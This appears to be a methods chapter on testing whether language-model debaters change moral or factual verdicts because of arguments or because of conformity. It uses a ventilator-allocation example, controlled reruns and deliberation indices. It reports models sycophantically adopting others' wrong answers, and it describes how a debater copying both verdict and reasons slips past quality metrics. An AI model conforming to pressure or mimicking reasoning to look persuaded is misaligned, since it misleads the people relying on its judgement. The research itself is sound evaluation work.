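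The order of events in the transcript can help show why debaters came to agree. Suppose five debaters all begin by wanting to draw lots for a ventilator, and all end by favouring the younger of two patients. If one of them pointed out in round 2 that the younger patient would probably need the ventilator for only three days, so the older patient could have it next, and the others changed their verdicts after that, they had a plausible reason to change. The organiser can give the same fact to a fresh debater who has not seen the discussion. If that debater also changes its verdict, the fact alone was probably enough to change the others' verdicts. If the verdicts moved a little every round and nobody added anything new, the discussion itself probably caused the change.

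## Testing whether arguments or pressure changed the verdicts

The transcript shows what B read before switching to A's verdict, but not whether B would have switched anyway. B's own explanation doesn't settle this either. *Who Convinced Whom?* reports an experiment that made three models answer immediately after reading the other debaters' messages, before they had written any reasoning. When the models changed their answers after a debate, they had already switched by that point in 49% to 65% of cases, compared with 13% to 35% when they reconsidered alone. The messages may well have persuaded them as they read, but an explanation written after the decision is poor evidence of what caused it.

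A better test is to rerun the same point in the debate with something removed, such as the other debaters' reasons. This is easy with language models because the organiser can copy the conversation up to that point and continue each copy differently.

### One debate in three versions

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used this method with five copies of GPT-4o. Each copy first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro on its own. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the researchers had second-round records for 1,040 of them, which left 5,200 first answers to follow. Each copy then answered these questions again in three separate conversations, all starting from its first answer:

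- **Alone:** it reconsidered without seeing anything from the others.
- **Verdicts only:** it saw the others' answers but not their reasons, which is stance-only exposure.
- **Verdicts and reasons:** it saw both, as in an ordinary debate.

The researchers then sorted the first answers by how little it took to change them.

| Category | What the debater did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | Changed its answer when asked again alone | 1,923 |
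| Strict conformity | Kept its answer alone, but switched to another debater's answer on seeing the verdicts | 960 |
| Reasoning-only adoption | Kept its answer in both those versions, but switched to another debater's answer on seeing the reasons | 487 |
| Other | Changed in some other way, for example to an answer nobody had given | 143 |
| Stable | Never changed | 1,687 |

These labels describe what the debaters did but not why. The label "strict conformity" would apply both to a debater that treated four opposing verdicts as evidence and to one that simply gave in.

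### What the experiment found

GPT-4o changed 36.98% of its first answers without any input from others and 50.56% when it could see verdicts and reasons. Most of the changes in the ordinary debate could therefore have happened without it, but someone who saw only that debate would probably have attributed all the changes to discussion.

Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same when the model was asked again, 29.30% changed to another debater's answer when the model saw only verdicts, without arguments. Debaters switched far more often when fewer others agreed with them. Among those that started with the right answer and kept it when re-asked alone, 68.4% switched to a wrong answer when none of the other four debaters shared theirs, compared with 6.3% when three of the four did.

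Because the questions had known answers, Hao and colleagues could check whether the changes were improvements. Of the 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The debaters that changed only after seeing reasons did no better, with 146 corrections and 166 new errors. So an organiser who finds that reasons changed B's mind still has to check whether those reasons were good.

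Exchanging reasons did not make the group's decisions more accurate than having each copy reconsider alone. The majority answer of the five copies was right on 76.22% of all 4,900 questions at the start, 77.35% after each copy had reconsidered alone, and 77.35% after a full exchange of reasons. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more text. Individual debaters benefited a little. On the disputed questions, they were right 42.17% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.87% after reading the others' reasons.

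### Suppressing good and bad changes together

Hao and colleagues then tried to reduce harmful conformity. They used the first-round answers to predict which debaters were most likely to adopt someone else's answer, and gave the top 20% an instruction encouraging independence. In that group, switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1 points and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy did not measurably change.

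Encouraging independence worked much better when the researchers used the answer key to choose which debaters to encourage. They picked out debaters that had started with the right answer and kept it when asked again alone, then intervened with those at the highest risk of conforming. Those debaters' accuracy rose by 14.6 points. In the ventilator case, nobody already knows which debater is right, so an organiser can't choose whom to protect in this way. Telling B to think independently may make B as resistant to A's best argument as to pressure.

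### How much the rates vary

The rates depend heavily on the model. The last column of this table uses the researchers' counts.

| Model | Changed its answer when asked again alone | Switched on seeing verdicts, among those that had not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 74% | 39% |

Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when re-asked alone, but only 48% when it saw the others' verdicts. Perhaps the verdicts anchored a model whose answers were otherwise unstable. Subtracting the first rate from the second would put the other debaters' influence at minus 26 points, which is absurd. Tracking individual answers avoids this problem, because a change counts as conformity only if the model kept that answer when re-asked alone. With Qwen3-Plus, though, that leaves only about a quarter of the answers to study.

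Small differences in wording also affect how often a model changes its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when told to "reconsider" it. The word "reconsider" may imply that the first answer was wrong. The organiser should therefore use the same request in every version of the debate and avoid "reconsider".

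### Adapting the method to a moral debate

The three versions also work for the ventilator case, which has no answer key, because none of the categories depends on one. They show what changed B's verdict, but not whether B should have changed it.

If B can choose only between treating the younger patient and holding a lottery, any change of verdict will match A's and look like adoption. With more options, some random changes will produce a verdict other than A's. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, 295 of the answers that changed after debaters saw verdicts became ones that no other debater had given. The organiser could add a weighted lottery and a committee decision to the options, or ask for a rating from 1 (certainly draw lots) to 7 (certainly treat the younger patient).

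Ratings on a scale are noisy. When Wang and Koch reworded a sample of their moral dilemmas without changing the substance, models gave all three wordings the same most likely rating in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas. It is best to decide beforehand what counts as a changed verdict, such as crossing the midpoint, so that a shift from 6 to 5 isn't counted as one afterwards.

The control has to resemble the real debate as closely as possible. One useful method, from *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), is to insert the debater's earlier position into the conversation as something the model itself has said. The next message then either reports another participant's estimate or, in the control, simply asks the model to reconsider. Wang and Koch similarly included trials that reminded a model of its earlier answer but gave no argument.

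Some evidence suggests that reasons matter on moral questions as well as factual ones. *Who Convinced Whom?* used 2,400 questions, 800 of them about values and moral judgement, and compared messages that contained only an answer with messages that contained only the reasoning. Across all the questions, seeing another debater's bare answer multiplied the odds that Qwen3.5-9B would prefer it to its own by about 1.8, while seeing the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. On the values questions, the reasoning accounted for 66% to 70% of the combined effect in all three models. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the reasoning was longer than the answer and probably gave the answer away.

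Human participants can't have the same debate twice, so the organiser can instead divide them at random into three groups. The organiser asks the first group again without any discussion, shows the second the verdicts, and shows the third both the verdicts and the reasons. Comparing the groups shows how many more people change their verdicts in one than in another, but not which individuals the reasons persuaded. Each group needs about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who change their verdicts.

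### Adding an irrelevant argument

A debater that changes its verdict only when given reasons may be responding to their content, or just to a longer and more serious-looking message. Hao and colleagues examined this with 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to talk out of a right answer. They told each model that the right answer was its own earlier answer, then showed it another debater's wrong answer in four forms. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

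| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that did nothing to solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but mistaken argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o changed its verdict more often after empty, generic text than after a bare claim, so much of its apparent openness to argument had nothing to do with the argument's content. All three models changed their verdicts most often after an argument about the question, which suggests that content has some effect. However, message length may also have contributed, because the generic text was about 130 tokens (units of text slightly shorter than a word) longer than the claim, and the argument was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text.

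DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted a verdict less often when it came with generic text than when it came alone. The argument seems to have added 25 points to the adoption rate compared with the generic text, but only 13 compared with the bare verdict. Obvious padding may lead a debater to treat the sender as less reliable, which makes the real argument look stronger than it is. The organiser should compare the real argument with both a bare verdict and an irrelevant argument, and rely on the smaller difference.

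For the ventilator debate, the irrelevant argument should end with A's verdict and match A's real argument in length and tone. It might explain how the ventilator's alarms work, when the ward opened and how the hospital trains its staff, then conclude that the younger patient should be treated. Two people outside the debate should confirm that none of these facts favours either patient.

Other researchers have used related controls. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) describes a design that gives a model an argument against its initial position, a neutral text, or nothing. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes a test that collects verdicts on dilemmas with and without morally irrelevant text placed before them. This test checks for a different problem, because irrelevant text might shift a verdict even when no debater has taken a side.

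Qian compared real arguments with filler on political and social questions. The model read either the other debater's actual reply or a neutral sentence repeated to about the same length, then rated its own earlier position from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). When both debaters were disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B rated its position 6.74 on average after the filler and 5.81 after the real reply. A second model, Inkling, rated its position 6.97 after the filler and 6.84 after the real reply.

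These ratings can show an effect that is missing from the verdicts, because the models rarely changed their verdicts. Even when Qian secretly instructed one debater to oppose its partner, the partner changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when the debate ran naturally. But the filler didn't state a verdict, so the drop in Qwen's rating combines the effect of the other debater's reasons with the effect of learning that that debater disagreed.

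### A worked example

In this invented example, 20 models with settled views each judge ten allocation cases like the ventilator case, which gives 200 verdicts. The organiser runs the three versions and then adds the irrelevant argument.

| Test | Verdicts tested | Changed | Did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked again alone | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Shown the others' verdicts | 140 | 42 | 98 |
| Shown verdicts and reasons | 98 | 21 | 77 |
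| Shown an irrelevant argument of equal length, among those 21 | 21 | 14 | 7 |

The first 60 changes are reconsideration instability, and the next 42 are what Hao and colleagues would call strict conformity. Another 21 debaters did not change when they saw the verdicts alone but did when they saw the reasons. Of these, 14 also changed when given an argument about ventilator alarms, so only the other 7 changes depend on the argument's content.

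If every debater that changed its verdict at an earlier step also changed it in the ordinary debate, an organiser who ran only that debate would have counted 60 + 42 + 21 = 123 changes. The 7 that depend on content are about 6% of those.

A's argument might have been able to persuade more than 7 debaters. Some of the 42 that changed on seeing the verdicts might also have changed on reading the reasons with the verdicts removed. The method can't detect this, because it assigns each change to the first thing that was enough to produce it. Leaving aside the 60 unstable verdicts, the argument might have been able to move as many as 49 debaters. To narrow this down, the organiser can show A's reasons, with the conclusion deleted, to the 42. If 30 of them change, and only 5 change for the irrelevant text with its conclusion deleted, A's argument was much stronger than the first count suggested.

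### Why one run is not enough

The 7 could also be too high, because models sometimes change their answers at random. Suppose the other debaters have no influence and each model changes its verdict at random in 10% of conversations. Of 200 verdicts, about 20 would change on re-asking, 18 of the remaining 180 on seeing verdicts, and 16 of the remaining 162 on seeing reasons. Only one or two of those 16 would also change in response to the irrelevant argument. About 15 changes would therefore pass every test, twice as many as in the example.

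Randomness on this scale is realistic. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each GPQA-Diamond question three times in identical conversations, and 22.4% of answer pairs disagreed, even with the temperature set to zero.

Another of their checks shows how unreliable a single run can be. They selected 145 cases in which GPT-4o had kept a right answer both when asked again and when shown another debater's wrong verdict. When they retested these cases in new conversations, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 45.5% of them after seeing only the verdict. The prompts also differed somewhat, so chance may not explain all of the change.

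A partial remedy is to count both the debaters that change only for the real argument and those that change only for the irrelevant one. To do this, the organiser gives the irrelevant argument to all 98 debaters that kept their positions despite the verdicts, including those the real argument didn't move. If the counts are 7 and 6, there is no sign that the argument's content mattered. If they are 7 and 0, chance is an unlikely explanation, since seven fair coin tosses all come up heads less than 1% of the time.

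It is better to repeat every version many times and compare rates. For a single debater, the results might look like this:

| What B sees | Switches to A's verdict in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 3 |
| A's verdict | 5 |
| A's verdict with an irrelevant argument | 6 |
| A's verdict with A's reasons | 14 |

B's chance of switching rises from 30% with the irrelevant argument to 70% with A's reasons. With only 20 runs each, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 68 points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. This comparison also lets us ask how much each influence adds, which is more sensible than asking whether B is persuaded or conforming.

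Even a precise switching rate can't show that following a verdict was unreasonable. On the disputed MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4o was right 42.17% of the time after reconsidering alone and 44.48% after seeing only the others' verdicts, so those verdicts carried some useful information. If B switches after seeing only A's verdict, the organiser knows that B didn't need A's reasons to switch, but not that B made a mistake.

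### Five further tests

The comparisons so far vary what a debater sees. An organiser can also vary who argues, when, and about what.

| Test | Result that would point to pressure |
|---|---|
| Reverse the speaking order | The agreed verdict changes to that of whoever now speaks first, or last |
| Swap the sides | The same debater prevails whichever verdict it defends |
| Attach the same argument to the opposite verdict | Debaters adopt the new verdict just as readily |
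| Ask again in private, and again later | The debater goes back to its original verdict |
| Apply the agreed principle to new cases | The debater's verdicts on them are the same as before the debate |

**Reversing the order** takes the least effort of these tests, and the Reddit debates described earlier show how much order can matter when models answer in turn. In simultaneous debates, the organiser can shuffle the order in which each debater reads the others' answers. When Hao and colleagues did this on GPQA-Diamond, the rate of strict conformity fell only slightly, from 29.15% to 27.22%. If A's verdict wins in both orders, order doesn't explain the result, but a majority or a sycophantic opponent still could.

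**Swapping the sides** separates the strength of a case from the strength of its advocate. Suppose Claude argues for choosing the younger patient, GPT argues for a lottery, and GPT gives way. The organiser then reruns the debate with the roles exchanged. If GPT gives way again, it may just yield more easily than Claude. If Claude gives way this time, the case for the younger patient has won with both advocates, so the choice of advocate can't explain the result, but a leaning that both models share could. To check for that, the organiser needs each model's verdict without an assigned side.

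People often can't defend a view they reject as well as one they hold, so with human debaters it is easier to keep the argument and change the name on it. *Who Convinced Whom?* describes a version of this for models, in which researchers swapped the text labelled as a model's own earlier answer with the text labelled as another debater's. The label alone multiplied the odds in favour of a text by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text elsewhere in the message made almost no difference. This fits the earlier finding that models favour answers labelled as their own, so the organiser should also try A's argument on B without a label.

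Some labels are reasonable grounds for changing a verdict, however. In the same work, describing a debater's track record on similar questions as strong rather than poor moved all three models more than describing the debater as a professor rather than a member of the public. A debater that trusts a good track record is responding to evidence, though not to the argument.

**Attaching an argument to the opposite verdict** tests whether debaters follow the reasoning or just the conclusion. Suppose A writes that the younger patient stands to gain 40 years and the older patient 10, and that the purpose of a ventilator is to give people more years of life. The organiser shows this argument to two groups of fresh debaters, ending it with "so treat the younger patient" for one group and "so draw lots" for the other. If both versions convert the same share of debaters, the reasoning did not cause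 the conversions. A debater's objection that the second ending doesn't follow is strong evidence that it read the argument.

The test needs an argument that clearly supports one conclusion over the other. "Each patient stands to lose everything" could support either a lottery or letting a doctor decide, so a debater who accepts either conclusion may be consistent. Both groups should also start with the same mix of verdicts. Otherwise, one conclusion may win more agreement only because more of its readers already held it.

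**Asking again in private** shows whether a debater has adopted a verdict or only voiced it. Baltaji and colleagues looked for debaters that said one thing in the group but gave a different answer in private both before and after. Among lone dissenters whose private answer was the same before and after, about 43% had voiced a different one during the debate. Conformity could explain this, but the figure was 71% in groups where all five members started with the same answer and had no opposing view to give in to. The model apparently said inconsistent things for other reasons, or the summaries of its statements were inaccurate, a problem the researchers acknowledge. A gap between public and private answers, like a change of verdict, therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the rate in groups that agreed from the start.

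**Asking again later** is a stronger test for people. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) treats a lasting shift as a sign that someone has made a view their own, and examines whether a conversation with a model still influences people weeks later. Immediate changes can be large. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after a model argued against it. The researchers note that nobody received the counterargument from a person, so the experiment can't show that people changed their judgements because the argument came from a model.

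Someone who changes their verdict during a debate but returns to the original a month later may have yielded to pressure, or may have forgotten the argument. The organiser can find out by asking what the argument was and then repeating it without saying who made it. If the person changes their verdict again, the argument itself probably had some influence.

Retesting a language model after a delay reveals little, because the model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless the organiser puts it there. Sticking to a verdict within a conversation is also poor evidence that the model was persuaded, because Wang and Koch found that models sometimes go on defending positions that researchers planted. A more useful test is to open a new conversation that contains the case and A's argument, but none of the names, votes or pleasantries from the debate.

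**New cases** show how far the agreement extends. Before the debate, the organiser collects B's private verdicts on ten cases in which "save the most years" and "draw lots" give different answers. Suppose B follows A's rule in one of them. If B accepts the rule during the debate but afterwards still follows it in only one or two of the ten, B has conceded little beyond the ventilator case.

B may also have changed for a narrower reason, such as the forecasts for these two patients being unusually reliable. The organiser should therefore ask B to write down the new reason, then have someone else choose ten cases, half where that reason supports A's verdict and half where it supports a lottery. If the reason persuaded B, B will treat the patient with more to gain when the forecasts are reliable and draw lots when they aren't. If B sides with A in all ten cases, the stated reason can't be what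 changed B's verdict. A model in B's role should judge the cases in a new conversation that includes its written reason but not the debate transcript. A fresh copy should also judge them without the reason, in case the model would have given the same verdicts anyway.

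## Rating the reasoning when there is no answer key

Rerunning a debate can show that A's reasons changed B's verdict, but a bad argument can change a verdict too. The judge therefore also has to rate the arguments, and can do much of this without deciding who should get the ventilator.

### What a rater can check

A rater can ask four questions whichever verdict is right.

| Question | A failure in the ventilator debate |
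|---|---|
| Did the debaters answer each other's objections? | B asks why a disability should count against a patient, and A repeats that 40 years are more than 10 |
| Do the premises support the conclusion? | B moves from "both patients have equal worth" to "draw lots" without explaining why a doctor shouldn't choose |
| Did the debaters consider everyone affected? | Neither mentions the staff who would have to carry out the rule |
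| Did they treat like cases alike? | A saves the most years until the patient with more to gain is a prisoner |

Software can help with some of the rating. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) measures "deliberation depth" by counting phrases such as "from her perspective" and "another option". This takes little effort, but a fluent model can use such phrases without considering anyone's perspective.

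The same work scores consistency as the share of pairs of dilemmas in which a model puts the same value first both times. If B puts equality first in four dilemmas out of five, 6 of the 10 pairs match and B scores 0.6. But B may have had a good reason to treat the fifth case differently. The rater should therefore choose the cases beforehand and write down why they are alike, though deciding that they are alike is partly a moral judgement. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) uses a pair of cases whose likeness nobody could dispute, offering "a boy vs. an elderly man" and then the same choice in the opposite order.

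### Coding speeches

The best-known measure of how well people argue is the Discourse Quality Index. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen and colleagues, 2003) bases it on Habermas's theory of discourse and illustrates it with a British House of Commons debate. Human coders rate each speech on several criteria, including justification, respect and willingness to seek compromise.

Raters score justification from 0 to 3. "Treat the younger patient" gives no reason and scores 0. "Treat the younger patient, who is only 35" scores 1, because it doesn't say why age matters. "Treat the younger patient, because they would gain 40 years and ventilators exist to give people more life" scores 2, because it makes one complete link between a reason and the conclusion. A speech with two complete links scores 3. Speakers also score 0 for ignoring counterarguments and 3 for acknowledging their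 value.

Steenbergen and colleagues say the index is reliable because it focuses on observable behaviour and has detailed instructions. But a speech with two complete justifications scores 3 even if both rest on false claims. Bächtiger and Lindell note that researchers have not set a threshold for high or low quality, so a score is useful mainly for comparing one debate with another.

Language models do well on this kind of measure. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports 1,320 discussions among groups of five models, scored with an automated version of the index. The discussions averaged 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for people in a Europe-wide citizens' forum. If nearly every debate between models is polite and full of reasons, the score is little help in deciding which ones to trust.

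### Whether reasons and options line up

The Deliberative Reason Index measures whether people who agree on the considerations also agree on the options. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Before and after a debate, each participant privately sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree" and ranks a short list of options.

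The researchers then calculate two correlations for every pair of participants, one for the statements and one for the options. A correlation of 1 means that the two people gave the same order, and −1 means opposite orders. Flechtner gives the formula as

DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × (sum over all pairs of |*c* − *p*|)

where *c* is a pair's correlation on considerations and *p* is its correlation on options. The score is 1 if the two are equal for every pair. Two people who disagree about everything can therefore be perfectly consistent, since their different conclusions match their different reasons.

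Suppose C, an intensive-care nurse, joins A and B. They rank only five considerations and four options, to keep the arithmetic short. Only C's ranking of the options changes during the debate.

| | A | B | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Considerations** | | | | |
| Years of life saved matter | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Forecasts are reliable | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The older patient has had more life | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
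| Each patient stands to lose everything | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The public must trust the rule | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Options** | | | | |
| Treat the younger patient | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Committee decides | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal lottery | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

For rankings of *k* items without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*k*(*k*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. A and B's rankings of the options differ by 3, 0, 0 and 3 places, so *S* = 18 and the correlation is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. The correlations for the other pairs are calculated the same way.

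| Pair | Considerations | Options before | Gap before | Options after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| A and C | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The gaps add up to 2.5 before the debate and 0.5 after it, so the index rises from 1 − (2/3) × 2.5 = −0.67 to 1 − (2/3) × 0.5 = 0.67. C shared most of B's reasons but began with A's verdict. The debate brought C's verdict into line with those reasons but did not change how much A and B disagree.

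The result depends on what the survey includes. If the organiser left out "each patient stands to lose everything", B's preference for a lottery could look inconsistent. Niemeyer and colleagues warn that scores are strictly comparable only when they come from the same survey. The manual for the index's software, *Package {deliberr}*, gives both an original and an adjusted formula, so anyone publishing a score should name the one they used.

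### What the index has found

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums, most of them made up of ordinary citizens. It rose in 16, and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level in 11. The largest rise, from −0.07 to 0.49, was among 12 Australians who discussed a road through the Daintree rainforest. They had agreed on many of the considerations from the start but not on what to do about the road. The researchers blame this mismatch on misleading claims from both sides of the public dispute.

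The design of the forum mattered more than the participants' age, gender or education. Scores rose most where participants did more "group building" at the start, such as working out their own rules for the discussion, and this helped most on complex issues. On those issues, scores tended to be lower when the forum had more direct influence on policy, perhaps because people argued strategically. The forums differed in many ways, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

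A Swedish study included a control group that answered the survey twice without deliberating. Its score fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while the scores of two groups that deliberated rose from 0.34 to 0.53 and from 0.43 to 0.67. Answering the survey a second time therefore doesn't explain the rise.

Language models gained much less than people. Flechtner reports 1,980 runs on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. A third of the runs were controls, in which the models answered the survey twice without a discussion. Models with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained about 0.03 over the controls, while people gained about 0.10. The largest gain was on a practical question about a bridge, and scores fell on contested questions such as a policy on begging. The models also began with about a third of the diversity of views of the human groups, so they had fewer differences to reason about.

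Giving the models personas based on real participants' answers made the groups more diverse than the human ones, but it did not improve the index. The models' agreement rose on considerations but not on options. Flechtner concludes that the models adjusted their reasons to fit their preferences. The figures don't quite support this, because such an adjustment would have raised the index. The test also covered only 60 debates on three topics.

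### Measuring the course of the debate

Both indices leave out who influenced whom. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, tried to measure this from the record of each round. Every debater states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a language model scores the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1. Four metrics describe the process:

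- **Engagement** is the average change in position from one round to the next, with each change multiplied by the reasoning score.
- **Responsiveness** measures how often debaters move closer to the average position the others held in the previous round, again weighted by the reasoning score.
- **Influence asymmetry** measures how concentrated influence is. A debater earns influence whenever someone else moves closer to its previous position. If *p* is a debater's share of all influence, asymmetry is 1 − *H* / log(number of debaters), where *H* is the sum of −*p* log *p*. It is 0 when all have equal influence and 1 when one debater has all of it.
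- **Balance** is (1 − largest one-round fall in the spread of positions / total fall) × (1 − reversals / (rounds − 2)). A reversal is a switch between converging and diverging. Balance is low if the group converges all at once or keeps going back and forth.

Two more metrics describe the outcome. Stability is the share of debaters who would not prefer a different final position, given where the others ended up. Welfare is the average change in how satisfied debaters say they are. But satisfaction may depend on who won. In the groups that Souma and colleagues told to refute each other, people tended to rate the decision lower when it did not reflect their original opinion.

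To check the process metrics, Pitre and colleagues instructed debaters to misbehave. In each case, the metric designed to detect the problem fell the most. Engagement fell by 81% when debaters refused to change position, responsiveness by 79% when they ignored each other, balance by 76% when they converged early, and equality of influence by 83% when one debater dominated.

They then showed human raters 60 pairs of debates about politics and 60 pairs about city planning, and asked which debate in each pair was the better deliberation. The table shows how often each measure picked the debate that most raters preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

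| Measure | City planning | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the debate reached consensus | 53–57% | 51–55% |
| Overall verdict of a language-model judge | 58–63% | 56–60% |
| Average of the four process metrics | 72–75% | 70–74% |

Consensus therefore barely predicted whether people thought a debate was good. But the researchers had told the raters to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are much the same qualities the metrics measure. The result shows that the metrics measure what they are meant to, but not that debates with high scores reach better verdicts.

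The researchers tested that separately on 100 questions with known answers. When most debaters began with a wrong answer, 74% of debates with high process scores ended with the right one, compared with 40% of those with low scores. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a group can't recover from a wrong answer unless someone changes position, and changing position raises engagement.

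Groups of identical models scored higher than mixed groups on stability (0.94 against 0.78) and welfare (0.56 against 0.35), but lower on balance (0.12 against 0.20). An organiser who looked only at whether the debaters were content with the result would have preferred the identical models.

One metric, asymmetry of influence, doesn't suit a debate between only two participants, A and B. If B moves toward A and A doesn't move, A has all the influence and asymmetry is 1, even if B moved because A's argument was excellent.

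### A debater that copies everything

Suppose C learns nothing from the debate but copies A's rankings of the options and the considerations. A and C now match perfectly, and the gap between B and C is 0.2, the same as between A and B. The index is 1 − (2/3) × 0.4 = 0.73, which is higher than the 0.67 that C's honest rethinking produced.

The index does catch a debater that copies only the verdict. If C takes over A's ranking of the options but keeps the original considerations, the score falls to −1.07. (Flechtner gives the range as −1 to 1, but the formula goes lower when the average gap exceeds 1.)

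Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that conformity on both reasons and options would raise the index. They reply that participants answered in private, so conforming gained them nothing socially, and that even pairs who still disagreed became more consistent. This is a good reply for their forums but a weaker one for language models. A model with the debate still in its input can repeat A's considerations in private as easily as in public. And if everyone ends up agreeing, there are no disagreeing pairs left to check.

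The Discourse Quality Index doesn't separate reasoned agreement from conformity either, because a copy of a good speech gets the same marks as the original. Copying would also increase the similarity between the values that debaters cite.

Pitre and colleagues' metrics only partly distinguish copying from persuasion. Suppose two debaters hold position 2 throughout a three-round debate, while a third, B, starts at −2 and jumps to 2 in round 2, copying their reasons so well that the message scores 0.9. B's move counts as responsive, and engagement is 0.9 × 4 / 6 = 0.6. Balance is 0 because all the convergence happened in one round, so this metric flags the copying. But balance would also be 0 if a decisive argument had persuaded B in round 2. If B copied in two steps, from −2 to 0 to 2, balance would be 0.5, the highest score possible in a three-round debate with any convergence.

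When the researchers instructed debaters to be sycophantic, engagement fell by 64%. But those debaters agreed without giving evidence, which should lower their reasoning scores. A debater that also copies the evidence could avoid the lower score. Telling the model judge to penalise repetition would not solve the problem, because a debater that has been persuaded may well repeat the argument that persuaded it.

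None of these measures reliably detects a debater that copies both the verdict and the reasons. Checking C's verdicts on new cases is more likely to detect one, but a capable copier could apply A's reasons to those cases too, so the organiser still needs the controlled reruns.

### Language models as judges

Automated scores depend on the model that assigns them, and that model may have its own moral leanings. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, including 143 moral dilemmas. Each model answered some questions directly, compared or scored prepared answers for opposite sides, and judged three-round debates between two models. It could remain neutral in every role.

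The models were generally most neutral when they answered directly. They took sides far more often when they compared two answers and, on moral dilemmas, after they read a debate. A model that calls the ventilator case debatable when an organiser asks about it may therefore still pick a winner when it judges A and B. In moral dilemmas, the judges often used utilitarian reasoning, such as saving more lives, which could give A an advantage before the debate begins.

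Radharapu and colleagues also conclude that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating. Their evidence is that each judge declared about the same share of ties when the debaters changed. But a judge could declare just as many ties and still choose different winners, so this result doesn't show that the arguments had no effect.

A judge of reasoning should not always be neutral, because one side may argue better. The organiser can test the judge for bias by giving it strong cases for both verdicts that human experts consider equally good. If it gives the case for the younger patient an 8 and the case for the lottery a 5, its scores for the real debate will probably favour A too. The judge should read the cases in both orders and answer the four questions separately, without naming a winner. The judges in this experiment included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old, but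 these precautions matter with newer models as well.

### What human raters add

People can notice problems that the debaters and a model judge all missed. An intensive-care nurse may know that a proposed rule is impossible to follow on a night shift, and a disabled rater may object to an assumption about quality of life that neither debater questioned. People can also agree fairly well on the quality of a debate. In the comparisons by Pitre and colleagues, the raters' agreement was 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

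Human raters have their own moral views, and telling them to ignore these may not be enough. The organiser should ask for each rater's verdict on the ventilator case beforehand, recruit equal numbers from both sides, and remove the debaters' names from the transcript. If even the raters who would draw lots say that A answered the objections better, their own verdict can't explain the score. If each side's raters score their own debater higher, the organiser should report the two averages separately, because a combined average would hide the split.

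## How much an agreement counts as evidence

Suppose the judge finds that A and B argued well and that A's reasons changed B's verdict. How much more confident the hospital should be in the rule they agreed on still depends on how often debaters like these would have agreed on a bad rule.

### Panels that accept almost anything

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. Call a proposal sound if it is what the hospital ought to do, and suppose the judge gives a proposal a 50% chance of being sound. A panel of debaters that accepts 95% of sound proposals and 90% of unsound ones then accepts it. The chance that it is sound is now

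(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51

so the agreement has added about one percentage point. If the panel accepts 60% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones, the same calculation gives 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

The stricter panel turns down many good proposals, but its acceptance is stronger evidence because it accepts good proposals 3 times as often as bad ones, compared with 1.06 times for the lenient panel. A refusal by either panel would lower the judge's belief that a proposal is good to 33%. But the lenient panel refuses only 7 or 8 proposals in 100, while the strict one refuses 60, so the hospital will rarely learn much from the lenient panel.

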